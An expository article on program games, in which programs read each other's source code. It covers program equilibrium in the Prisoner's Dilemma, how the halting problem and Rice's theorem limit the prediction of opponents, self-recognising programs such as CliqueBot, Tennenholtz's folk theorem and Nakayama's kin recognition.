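# The halting problem and decision procedures that read the other agent's source code

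## Games between programs that read each other's code

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the other player's source code as input and outputs an action, and the two actions determine the payoffs. Economists began studying these games in the 1980s, and computer scientists took them up later. The games are attractive because a program can make its cooperation depend on the kind of program it faces, which a player in an ordinary one-shot game cannot do.

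The most obvious use for the other program's code is to predict what that program will do. But no single method can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever finish. This result, known as the halting problem, goes back to Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. If a player cannot tell whether its opponent will produce an action at all, it seems unlikely to be able to predict which action. Much of the theory of program games is about how far this limitation extends, and what else in the opponent's code a player could base its decision on.

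### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard test case is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave it these payoffs, with Row's payoff first:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

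Howard listed three arguments for defecting. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Defecting also guarantees at least 1, while cooperating can leave a player with 0. The strongest argument is dominance, meaning that defecting is better whatever the other player does. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The same holds for Column, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

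The game theorist Anatol Rapoport offered a counterargument in 1966, though he did not press it hard. In his view, two fully rational players in identical positions will reason identically, just as two good students given the same sum will reach the same answer. Column will therefore decide whatever Row decides, so the choice is between 2 each and 1 each. Howard found this argument strange and, instead of trying to settle it for people, replaced them with programs, for which one can check whether an opponent reasons the same way.

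### Program games and program equilibrium

X(Y) denotes the action that program X outputs when given the source code of program Y. If Row submits X and Column submits Y, Row plays X(Y) and Column plays Y(X), and the table above gives the payoffs. The players now choose among programs, and the original game only converts the programs' outputs into payoffs.

A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays fixed. It is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term.

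- Both players submit a program that ignores its input and defects. Each gets 1. A player who switches still faces a defector and gets 1 at most, so this is a program equilibrium. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove the general version: every Nash equilibrium in definite actions survives as a program equilibrium of programs that always play those actions.
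- Both players submit a program that ignores its input and cooperates. Each gets 2, but either could switch to the defecting program and collect 3. This is not an equilibrium.
- Both players submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself (CliqueBot, in the later literature). Each gets 2. Any switch makes the other program defect, which leaves the switcher with 1 at best.

So a cooperative equilibrium exists in a game where defection is the dominant action. The dominance argument is still correct, but it compares Row's two actions while holding Column's action fixed. When a player submits a different program, the other program reads different text and may act differently.

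These definitions assume that X(Y) exists, but it may not, because X might run forever on the input Y. A total program halts with an answer on every input, while a partial program may run forever on some inputs. Game theorists have dealt with partial programs in different ways. Howard's rules required an answer within a set time or number of steps. Tennenholtz wrote the players' programs in a language without loops, where every program trivially halts, and noted that any other language would require halting as a separate condition. Duclaux and colleagues require the set of permitted programs to be "mutually halting", meaning that every program in the set must halt when given the code of any program in the set. This requirement is weaker than totality because a program may still run forever on inputs from outside the set.

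### Early history

The idea of playing against an opponent whose program is visible came from the economist Ken Binmore, who suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a text, here the player's program. Howard took up the suggestion and showed that a program can recognise a copy of itself and cooperate with it. Just before publication, Howard discovered that R. P. McAfee had established the same result and applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma in an unpublished 1984 paper, "Effective Computability in Economic Decisions".

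In the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other but could not read each other's code. One entry, by J. Graaskamp, tried to recognize a copy of itself from the other program's first 56 moves. A program that can read its opponent's source code can recognize a copy without any history of play, even in a game that lasts a single round.

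Some of the first results were negative. Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, showed that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. Rubinstein (1998), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, brought the negative and positive results together in a short chapter on machines that read each other's descriptions. Tennenholtz then revived the subject for computer scientists, with software agents on the internet in mind. He traced its central idea to John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The name "open-source game theory" was in use by 2019, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) treats "open-source game" and "program game" as synonyms.

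### The halting problem

The halting problem is to write a total program H that takes any program P and any input x, and returns "halts" if P eventually stops on x and "runs forever" if it does not. No such H exists. Strachey (1965) recalled in a letter to *The Computer Journal* that Turing had told him a proof of this in a railway carriage in 1953. Strachey forgot the details and was left with the uneasy feeling that the proof must be long or complicated, but it takes only a few lines.

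Suppose H exists. Use it to build a program G that takes the code of a program P as input and does the following:

1. It runs H on the pair (P, P), which asks whether P halts when given its own code.
2. If H returns "halts", G goes into an endless loop.
3. If H returns "runs forever", G stops.

When G runs on its own code, it loops forever if H returns "halts" for the pair (G, G) and stops if H returns "runs forever". H is wrong in both cases and has no other answers available, so H cannot exist.

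The theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs. For many programs the answer is obvious, as it is for any program without loops. If P halts on x, running it will eventually show this. But no method can identify every case in which a program never halts. Running the program isn't enough, because one that has run for a million steps may stop at the next.

Rubinstein handled partial programs by assigning each player a fixed action for the case where a machine never halts. This rule is well defined, since a machine either halts or does not. But no referee could run the game by it, because the referee would first have to know that the machine would never halt.

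Rice's theorem, which H. G. Rice published in 1953, extends the undecidability of halting to program behaviour in general. If a property depends only on what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no total program can decide for every program whether it has the property. For example, no such program can correctly sort all programs into those that cooperate on every input and those that do not.

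### How a program can refer to its own source code

A program that cooperates only with its own copy needs access to its own text. The rules of the game could provide that text, but Howard and Rubinstein did not assume this, and the assumption is unnecessary.

At first sight there is a problem. A program cannot contain its complete source code as a stored passage, because, as Rubinstein points out, the full program includes more symbols than the passage does. Howard's way round this was to store only half of the program and use that half twice. Here is the method in plain English. Call the instructions A. They direct the reader to take the passage that stands in quotation marks after the instructions, and then to make two checks on the candidate text:

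1. The candidate begins with that passage.
2. The remainder of the candidate is the same passage again, this time inside quotation marks.

If both checks succeed, the algorithm returns "same algorithm". Otherwise, it returns "different algorithm". The complete algorithm is A followed by A in quotation marks. Since the quoted passage is A, only the algorithm's own text can pass both checks. There is no regress, because the quoted half does not need to contain a quotation of its own.

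Howard also printed a working 37-line version in BASIC. Lines 10 to 180 hold the instructions, lines 190 to 360 repeat them as data, and line 370 ends the program. The program goes through this data twice, comparing it first with the opening half of the other program and then with the half marked as data.

Programmers know the same trick from quines, which are programs that print their own source code. Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, is the general statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives this form of it as a corollary: for every computable f(x, y), possibly partial, there is a program n that computes f(n, y) on any input y. One can therefore write a program as though it received its own source code as an extra input x, and the theorem supplies a program n that behaves the same way without that input.

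The construction follows Howard's closely. Let s(a, b) be the text of program a with b written in as its first input. A total program can produce s(a, b) because this only requires editing text. Let e be a program that computes f(s(x, x), y) on inputs x and y, and let n be s(e, e). Running n on y is then the same as running e on inputs e and y, which computes f(s(e, e), y) = f(n, y). The program n, which is e with its own text written in as its first input, corresponds to A followed by A in quotation marks.

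In program games, it therefore makes no real difference whether the rules give each program its own code, and a program can legitimately include phrases such as "if the opponent cooperates with me". The theorem also justifies the even shorter proof in Strachey's letter, where a routine applies the supposed halting test to itself and then does the opposite of what the test predicts.

### Text, proof and behaviour

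A program meant to cooperate if the other player is going to cooperate can base its action on the other program's code in three ways, and the halting problem affects them very differently.

A program's action can depend on the text of its opponent's code. Checking whether Y is identical to X means comparing two finite strings symbol by symbol, which ends at the latest when the shorter string runs out. Rice's theorem does not apply, because two programs can behave identically and still differ in their text, if only by an extra space. Rubinstein contrasts "I play C if and only if my opponent is like me", which a machine can carry out, with "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C", which as it stands is not an algorithm.

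X's action can depend on what X can prove about Y. X can search a formal proof system, such as Peano Arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers), for a proof of at most k symbols that Y(X) = C. With an alphabet of m symbols, there are m + m² + … + mᵏ strings to try. This number is huge but finite, and checking whether a string is a valid proof is mechanical, so the search always ends. If the system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, finding a proof guarantees that Y will cooperate. If X finds no proof, Y may still cooperate, because the search rules out only proofs of at most k symbols. Without the limit on length, X could search forever for a proof that doesn't exist.

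The action can also depend on Y's behaviour, on whether Y(X) is actually C. This is what most people mean by predicting an opponent, and it is the only one of the three options directly affected by the halting problem. Whether Y outputs C on a particular input is a property of what Y computes, and only some programs have it, so by Rice's theorem no total program can decide it correctly for every Y. Text comparison and bounded proof search avoid this problem by answering an easier question, which can always be answered but is not quite the one the player cared about.

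Policies that depend on the other player's behaviour bring a second difficulty, which is easily confused with the first. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Row's policy is to do the same as Column and Column's is to do the opposite of Row, so no pair of actions satisfies both. If instead each player's policy is to imitate the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit, and the policies don't determine which occurs. Unlimited computing power would not remove these problems, because they lie in the policies themselves. Nigel Howard (a different Howard), who was probably the first to study such conditional strategies systematically, avoided them by arranging strategies in levels and letting each respond only to those from the level below.

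The philosopher Peter Danielson allowed any program to read and execute any other, and accepted that some pairs may loop forever without making a move. The simplest such loop occurs when each program runs the other to determine what it will do. X runs Y, which runs X, which runs Y again, and neither ever reaches an action.

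## Why no total procedure can answer every opponent correctly

Two programs that each run the other never reach an action. The natural repair is to insist on a program that always stops, and then to look for a better way of predicting the opponent than running it. Suppose a programmer wants such a program, F, to follow this rule against every opponent q:

F(q) = C if and only if q(F) = C.

F would then cooperate with exactly those programs that cooperate with it. No total program can do this, because anyone who has F's code can write, in a few lines, an opponent that F gets wrong.

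### The contrary program

Given a total program F, build a program K that ignores its input and does the following:

1. It obtains its own source code, by the recursion theorem.
2. It runs F on that source code until F outputs an action, F(K).
3. It outputs the other action: D if F(K) = C, and C if F(K) = D.

Now let F play against K. If F cooperates, K defects, so K exploits F. If F defects, K cooperates, so F has defected on a cooperator. Both outcomes break the rule, and F has no other action. We assumed only that F is total, so the argument applies to every total program. This is the proof of the halting theorem with "cooperates" and "defects" in place of "halts" and "runs forever".

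K is total, since step 2 always finishes because F halts on every input, and the other steps are trivial. Admitting only halting programs to a tournament therefore wouldn't solve the prediction problem, because K would qualify and F would still be wrong about it.

K also plays the same action against everybody, since it ignores its input. It therefore behaves like one of the two simplest players, the program that always cooperates or the program that always defects. F may well recognise these players when their code is a single line, but it cannot recognise every program that behaves like one of them.

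Depending on how F works, it either cooperates with a contrary program that defects or defects against one that cooperates. "Always cooperate" makes the first mistake, and "always defect" makes the second. CliqueBot also makes the second, because its contrary program K can't be a copy of it, since the two give opposite outputs when run on K. A program that cooperates only when it finds a short enough proof that the opponent cooperates makes the second mistake too.

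K works against one particular F, but Rubinstein describes a single machine, U, that no other machine ever predicts correctly. On input q, U runs q on U's own code and, if q produces an action, outputs the other one. Every total program is therefore wrong about U. But U is not total. It never finishes when it plays against a copy of itself, because any action it output would have to differ from itself. For the same reason, no total program could contradict all total programs at once.

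### The program that simply runs its opponent

Let S be the plain simulator, which runs its opponent q on S's source code and outputs whatever q outputs. If q is total, the run finishes and S(q) = q(S). S therefore follows the rule against every total opponent, which no total program can do.

Rubinstein builds such a machine without giving it access to its own description. The machine searches a list of all possible machines until it finds its own description, using the kind of self-recognition that Howard used. It then passes its own description and the opponent's to a universal machine, which can run any other machine from its description.

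The contrary-program argument does not apply to S. If someone builds K against S, the two programs run each other forever, so K is not total and is not a counterexample to S's guarantee about total opponents.

S is only partial, because it never halts against a copy of itself, the opponent one would most like it to cooperate with. A program cannot solve this by first checking whether the simulation will end. Rubinstein adapts the proof of the halting theorem to show that no machine can determine, for every opponent, whether that opponent halts when given the machine's own description.

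### What a wrong answer costs

So far, a "wrong" answer has meant one that breaks the rule, but breaking the rule doesn't always lose points. When F defects on its contrary program K, F gets 3 and K gets 0, which is a good result for a player who cares only about the payoff. Showing that undecidability makes a total program lose points requires a different family of opponents.

For each program p, with its input written in, let q_p be the opponent that does the following:

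1. It runs p.
2. If p halts, it runs the other player's program on q_p and copies the action that comes out.

The second step finishes whenever the other player is total. If p never halts, q_p never outputs an action, and the rules have to supply one, such as the default outcome D that *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) suggests. With silence counted as defection, a total program F gets these payoffs against q_p:

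| | F plays C | F plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **p halts, so q_p copies F** | 2 | 1 |
| **p never halts, so q_p counts as defecting** | 0 | 1 |

The best move against q_p is therefore C if p halts and D if it does not. Suppose some total procedure F chose the best move against q_p for every program p. We could then find out whether any p halts by writing q_p, running F on it and reading off the answer. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so F must be wrong about at least one q_p.

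F must be wrong about infinitely many opponents. If it made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could combine it with a finite table of corrections, and the two together would decide halting. The argument holds even though nobody would know what to write in the table, because the halting theorem rules out the existence of such a program, not just our ability to find it. Adding exceptions to F by hand as its failures are discovered therefore always leaves infinitely many failures.

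Each mistake lowers F's score by exactly one point. A designer can partly control which mistakes F makes. For example, a program that always defects never gets 0, but it also never gets the 2 available when p halts. More generally, if F never cooperates with a silent q_p, it must defect on infinitely many opponents that would have copied its cooperation.

The convention about silence does not matter here. If silence counted as cooperation, F would get 2 for cooperating with a silent q_p and 3 for defecting. F would still do best by playing C exactly when p halts, and a mistake would still lose it a point.

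*On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the same kind of reduction to prove that a question about collusion between players is undecidable. For each machine M, the proof constructs two players for which the answer is yes exactly when M halts. The forum post *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both* describes a case with no opponent, in which an agent chooses between YES and NO and receives a higher payoff for the correct answer to some instance of the halting problem. An agent that always chose the better option would solve the halting problem, so every computable decision procedure must choose the worse option in at least one case. In the program game, an opponent can pose the same question by building it into its own code.

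### Ways round the result

The contrary-program argument depends on F halting on every input, following the rule against every opponent, and facing opponents that can run F's code. Dropping any of these conditions, or replacing the rule, makes it possible to avoid the argument's conclusion.

- F can be allowed to run forever on some inputs, as the plain simulator does. The rules of the game then need an action for silent players. If silence counts as defection, two plain simulators get 1 each.
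- F can stop investigating at some limit and take a default action. This makes F total, at the price of wrong answers about some opponents. Defaulting to D means missing some cooperators, and defaulting to C means that some defectors exploit F.
- The rules can restrict the opponents. This may mean a list of admissible programs, or a language in which no program can evaluate all the programs of that language, so that nobody can write K.
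- F can base its action on something decidable, such as the opponent's text, and give up on matching the opponent's behaviour.

Duclaux and colleagues require programs to halt against each other. This guarantees that every match has an outcome, but not that a program can predict its opponents. The requirement excludes the plain simulator, which would have followed the rule, but allows K to play against a total F, because both halt on every input.

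The result also doesn't prevent total programs that read code from cooperating in equilibrium. CliqueBot cooperates this way, even though it breaks the rule when it plays its own contrary program, K. A contrary program gains only when F cooperates with it. CliqueBot defects against K while K cooperates, so a player who switches to K against CliqueBot gets 0 instead of 2.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Many total programs are unexploitable. The contrary program shows only that each of them must defect against some opponent that cooperates. Howard had already noted that players who know each other's algorithms may be able to recognise each other without being able to predict each other's moves.

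### Best replies in a single game

Economists usually asked the slightly different question of whether a machine could always play a best reply, the action with the highest payoff given the opponent's actual action. This is trivial in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where D is always the best reply, but it can be impossible in other games. Anderlini's impossibility result is of this type, and Rubinstein worked through small examples that show what the result depends on.

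One of these is the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players choose between a and b and get nothing unless they choose the same. If both choose a, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose b, the payoffs are reversed. Suppose a player whose machine never stops plays b by default. The plain simulator then always plays a best reply. If the opponent's machine outputs a or b, the simulator outputs the same. If the opponent's machine never stops, neither does the simulator, so both players default to b and still match. The same method works in any game whose default actions form a Nash equilibrium.

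Now let player 1's default be a and player 2's be b. Player 2 can submit a machine that runs player 1's machine and outputs the action that does not match. If player 1's machine never stops, player 2's doesn't either, and the defaults do not match. So player 1 has no machine that always plays a best reply. The only change is the rule for what happens when a machine fails to answer, and ordinary game theory has no such rule.

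Rubinstein also gives a game in which running forever is never any use to player 1, who chooses the row:

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays b** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays c** | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

If a player's machine does not halt, that player takes the default action, b. Player 1's best reply to a is a, and the best reply to b is c. The default is never a best reply, so a machine that always plays a best reply would have to halt against every opponent. But player 2 can submit a machine that runs player 1's machine, then plays b if the result is a and plays a if the result is c. Player 1's machine cannot play a best reply against this opponent.

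Anderlini's *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games* shows that the impossibility also holds when all the machines are economically optimizing ones. This answers the objection that player 2's machine is perverse, since it takes 2 instead of 3 when player 1 plays a, apparently just to be unpredictable, and that a theory of rational play might ignore such opponents. Anderlini interpreted the main results as following from the impossibility of always deciding whether a player is rational. If so, telling a machine to worry only about rational opponents is of limited help, since it can't always tell which opponents those are.

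Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, reached a more positive conclusion by restricting the games as well as the opponents. If both players' algorithms are common knowledge, a player can act rationally within a natural class of solvable games against opponents who use rational algorithms, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Canning also showed that rational play is possible on many other domains of games and opposing algorithms, but that no single algorithm is rational on all of them. This fits Rubinstein's examples, where a machine that is perfect under one pair of default actions fails under another.

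Some of the difficulty can arise even when no player reads another's code. Every finite game with computable payoffs has an equilibrium in which all players use computable strategies, but no algorithm can find an equilibrium for every such game (Prasad 2009, *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games*). The same is true of best replies, where each case has a computable answer but no single method finds them all.

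This result may not matter much for economics. Rubinstein, who wrote a book on bounded rationality, did not think the nonexistence of an always-rational machine did much to justify the subject. He thought ordinary limits on time, memory and the ability to observe caused more interesting difficulties.

### Opponents with no computable best reply

In a one-shot program game, every opponent has a best reply among programs. Only finitely many payoffs are possible, so some program earns the highest payoff that anyone can earn against that opponent. But there is no general method for finding that program. In a game repeated forever, where players see each other's past moves but not each other's code, some opponents have no best reply among programs, even if the designer of the reply knows the opponent's strategy completely.

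Earlier work on repeated games had modelled players as finite automata, machines with a fixed amount of memory. Every automaton has a best reply that is also an automaton, but an automaton may be unable to find it, whereas a Turing machine always can. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, asked whether making the players Turing machines solves this problem, and found that it does not. In a large class of games with discounting, where later rounds count for less, some computable strategies have no computable best reply. This class includes the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

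Vicki Knoblauch had already proved a similar result for the Prisoner's Dilemma with average payoffs. The method is easiest to follow in Dargaj and Simonsen's construction in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games* (2020). They first number all programs and define two sets. The number t is in set A if program t outputs 0 when given t as input, and in set B if the program outputs anything else. If program t never halts on t, t is in neither set.

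Let A be the set of numbers n for which program n outputs 0 on input n, and B the set for which it outputs 1. No total program can answer "A" for every member of A and "B" for every member of B, whatever it answers for other numbers. Suppose a total program G could. Let program k, on input n, output 1 if G answers "A" for n and 0 if G answers "B". If G answers "A" for k, program k outputs 1 on input k, so k is in B and G is wrong. If G answers "B" for k, program k outputs 0 on input k, so k is in A and G is again wrong.

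Player 2 can turn this into a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used so far, it works as follows:

1. In ordinary rounds both players are supposed to cooperate. If player 1 defects in one, player 2 defects forever.
2. Rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are tests. In round 2ᵗ, player 1 must play C if t is in A and D if t is in B. If t is in neither set, any action will do.
3. Player 2 does not know the right answers either. As the game goes on, player 2 runs the numbered programs for more and more steps, and checks player 1's old answers against any results that come in.
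4. If an old answer turns out to be wrong, player 2 defects forever.

Player 2's strategy is computable, since each round requires only a finite number of steps. A player 1 who answered every test correctly would average 2 in the long run, because the tests become too rare to affect the average. Nobody can do better, because player 1 gets at most 1 per round once player 2 starts to defect forever. But no program can pass every test, since it would then separate A from B. So every computable strategy for player 1 eventually answers a test incorrectly or defects in an ordinary round, and ends with an average of at most 1.

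Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* shows that player 2 needs only polynomial time for this, meaning that the computing time per round grows no faster than some fixed power of the round number. Even then, no computable strategy for player 1 comes close to the optimum. This remains true when player 1 gets a grace period, meaning that its strategy is compared only with others that made the same moves in some initial stretch of the game.

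These results depend on player 2's ability to punish. Dargaj and Simonsen show that, with average payoffs, computable strategies without computable best replies exist exactly when player 1 has at least two actions and player 2 can hold player 1 below player 1's highest possible payoff. One pass through the payoff table is enough to check this. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets the condition, because player 1 can get 3 if player 2 cooperates and at most 1 if player 2 defects. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they do not. The player who wants a match can always win the round by predicting the other's move, so the other player cannot punish. Fortnow and Whang found that a single computable strategy is optimal in this game against all polynomial-time opponents.

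### No program is best against all opponents

Punishment also rules out a best program, for a reason unrelated to computability. Barasz and colleagues asked whether some program X could earn, against every opponent, at least as much as any other program earns against that opponent. No program can, because an opponent Y could defect if its input is exactly the text of X and cooperate with every other program. X gets at most 1 against Y, while a program that always defects gets 3. If X is itself that program, a copy with an extra space in its code gets 3.

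Y only compares two texts, so it always halts and predicts nothing. More computing power would not help X against Y. If X could consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers every question about whether an ordinary program halts, it could predict every ordinary opponent, including the q_p family and any contrary program that has no oracle of its own. It would still get at most 1 against Y, because correctly predicting that Y will defect does not make Y cooperate.

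An opponent can reward or punish any feature of a program in this way. TrollBot, an example from the same paper, cooperates with a program if it can prove that the program would cooperate with one that always defects, which most designers would regard as a bug. In repeated games, Fortnow and Whang call strategies "vengeful" if they penalise a player forever for some early move. They also describe opponents that defect until player 1 happens to play a particular sequence of moves, which acts as a password, and then cooperate for as long as player 1 defects. Each of these opponents is a small automaton, and the best reply is obviously to play the password and then defect. But player 1 doesn't know the password, and the number of possible passwords doubles with every extra move in it.

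Barasz and colleagues did not expect an opponent like TrollBot to arise naturally. They hoped someone could turn this intuition into a precise criterion for a good program, but had none themselves. On this view, whether a program is good depends on which opponents it is likely to face. Howard had reached a similar view in 1988, remarking that there may be no best program for all populations of opponents, just as there was none in Axelrod's tournaments.

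## Comparing program text instead of predicting behaviour

CliqueBot only compares its opponent's text with its own. It doesn't predict the opponent's behaviour or run the opponent's code, so it halts even against a program that would run forever. Howard called the strategy MIRROR. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself. In Tennenholtz's notation it is `IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1,0) ELSE DO(0,1)`, where P1 and P2 are the players' texts and the numbers in brackets are the probabilities of cooperating and defecting.

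Two copies of CliqueBot form an equilibrium, since a player who switches to another program gets at most 1 point instead of 2. This would hold even if exploiting a cooperator earned 300 points instead of 3, because CliqueBot cooperates only with its own copy, which cooperates back.

Howard imagined a tournament between five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, with every program playing every other once. A defector gets 1 from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A MIRROR program gets 2 from each of the four other copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. Nakayama concludes in *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* that CliqueBots can invade a population of defectors, because they do as well as the defectors against defectors and better against each other, and that defectors cannot invade a population of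 CliqueBots.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Text comparison can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them by each choosing an action, possibly at random but independently of the others. They are individually rational if every player gets at least their minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player to if the player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the minimax payoff is 1. Game theorists call the result a folk theorem after similar results for repeated games, where players punish a deviation in later rounds.

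For two players, the program contains an agreed strategy for each player and a punishment strategy for each, which holds the other player to the minimax payoff. It then does the following:

1. It checks which player it is acting for.
2. It compares the other player's text with its own.
3. If the texts match, it plays that player's agreed strategy.
4. If they do not match, it plays that player's punishment strategy.

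Step 1 allows the same text to play two roles. With more than two players, the program checks the other texts in order and helps punish the first player whose text doesn't match. If two players deviate together, the others punish only one of them, but a program equilibrium only has to deter players from deviating alone.

If both players submit this program, each gets the agreed payoff. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program punishes them, leaving them with at most their minimax payoff, which is no better than the agreed payoff. The program carries out the punishment even if this also hurts the player who submitted it.

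Conversely, in any program equilibrium of a two-player game, the payoffs are feasible and each player gets at least their minimax payoff. The payoffs are feasible because the programs randomise independently. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a strategy that earns at least the minimax payoff whatever the other player does. A player who was getting less could therefore do better by switching to a program that always plays this strategy.

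Some of these equilibria are very uneven. Suppose the agreed strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma have Row always cooperate and Column cooperate half the time. Row gets 1 on average and Column gets 2.5. Row does no better than under mutual defection, but cannot gain by switching, so this is also an equilibrium. The theorem gives no reason to expect mutual cooperation instead.

The independence condition rules out some payoffs. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players who could see the same coin toss could both play a on heads and b on tails, for an average of 1.5 each. Players who randomise separately cannot achieve this, because they sometimes fail to match. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) therefore states Tennenholtz's theorem for payoffs that are feasible "without correlation", and treats games with a shared source of randomness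 separately. Tennenholtz also noted that a finite program can store probabilities only to a limited precision, so it can only approximate some strategies.

### The cost of an added space

In all these equilibria, the players must submit identical text. Howard pointed out that anyone can make a new self-recognising program by adding a few spaces to one line of the BASIC listing and making the same change to the stored copy of that line. The new program cooperates with its own copies, but it and the original defect against each other. Two programmers who had the same idea but typed it differently therefore get 1 each instead of 2.

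Forgetting to change the stored copy is worse. The edited program still compares its opponent with the original text, so it cooperates with the original. The original finds a mismatch and defects, so the edited program gets 0 and the original gets 3.

Two versions of CliqueBot that defect against each other are not in equilibrium, since either player could gain a point by submitting the other's version. But the players choose simultaneously, and if both switch, the texts still don't match. They need to agree on a text beforehand, which is hard for strangers. Cooper and colleagues call equilibria that depend on matching text "extremely fragile" and give the example of a slightly different CliqueBot from another community. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) makes the same objection using programming languages, since a version written in C++ and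 one written in Python would defect against each other.

One remedy is to give the program a list of other texts to accept. The designer then has to make sure that every program on the list would cooperate in return. LaVictoire and colleagues regard this as a patch, because the designers of any two cooperating programs still have to anticipate each other's work.

Accepting every nearly identical text would be unsafe, because replacing a single C with a D turns CliqueBot into a program that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues describe "diff meta-games", in which each program receives only a number measuring how similar the two programs are and sets its probability of cooperating based on that number. Cooperation can be an equilibrium only if switching to a defecting program changes the number, since otherwise the other program would keep cooperating.

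### Comparing only part of the program

Howard suggested a more sophisticated program that would find the subroutine its opponent uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperate if that subroutine was identical to its own. The rest of the two programs could be completely different. They could even keep records of earlier games, as long as the subroutine ignored them. Howard used this design to answer the objection that two players with the same program are one individual, and so aren't playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

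Howard also compared text recognition with the green-beard effect in biology. A gene might give its carriers a conspicuous label, such as a green beard, and also make them altruistic towards anyone with the label. Mutants with the beard but without the altruism could exploit the altruists. Howard argued that programs that recognise each other's text are safe from this because the text is both the label and the gene.

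Comparing subroutines is riskier than comparing whole programs, as CliqueBot does. A designer could paste the cooperative subroutine into a program that calls a different one, so the program would pass the comparison but could still defect. Because of the halting problem, no general method can determine which subroutine a program written in an unrestricted programming language will eventually call. The rules could avoid this problem by requiring that every program have a self-contained Prisoner's Dilemma routine in a marked place and that only this routine be run.

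Howard noted that a small change to the self-recognition algorithm gives two programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other but defect against their own copies. One way to build them is to make them identical except for a label, which is 1 in P and 2 in Q. Each program obtains its own text, changes the label to the other number, and cooperates only if the opponent's text matches the result. If Row submits P and Column submits Q, they get 2 each, and this is an equilibrium for the same reason as with CliqueBot. If both submit P, they get 1 each. Howard saw this as a model of symbiosis, in which the cooperating individuals need not be related.

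### Recognising padded copies

Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, found a way for a program to cooperate with infinitely many different program texts without risking exploitation. The method uses a finite set M of redundant instructions, which have no effect on what a program does. Two programs are kin if they can be made identical by deleting instructions in M from the end of each. A kin-recogniser cooperates with its kin and defects against everyone else.

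If M has m instructions, there are mⁿ ways to add n of them to a program. The family is therefore infinite unless M is empty, in which case the kin-recogniser is CliqueBot. Checking kinship still takes finite time, because each text has finitely many instructions to delete. By the recursion theorem, there is a program that applies this check to its opponent's text and its own.

Let x be a kin-recogniser. Padding x does not change its behaviour, and a padded copy has the same kin as x, so the copy is a kin-recogniser too. Any two members of the family cooperate. A player who switches to a program outside the family gets at most 1, because the other program defects, while switching to another member leaves the player's payoff unchanged. So every pair of family members is a program equilibrium.

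Nakayama's redundant instructions come at the end of the program, but the method works for any decidable equivalence relation that groups together only programs with the same behaviour. For example, a program could delete all redundant spaces from both texts before comparing them, so that versions of it that differed only in spacing would cooperate with each other.

### Why no program can recognise all its relatives

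Ideally, x would cooperate with every program that behaves the same way as x. But by Rice's theorem, no total program can decide for every y whether y computes the same function as x. The family that x accepts is decidable, so there must be some program z that computes the same function as x but is not kin to it.

When z plays x, z cooperates, because it does what x would do against a copy of x. But x defects because z is not kin, so x gets 3 and z gets 0. Against its own copy, z defects, just as x does against z. Nakayama calls z an altruist. Howard's program with the extra spaces and the unchanged stored copy is the same kind of altruist towards the original. Altruists don't survive in Nakayama's evolutionary analysis, because kin-recognisers exploit them.

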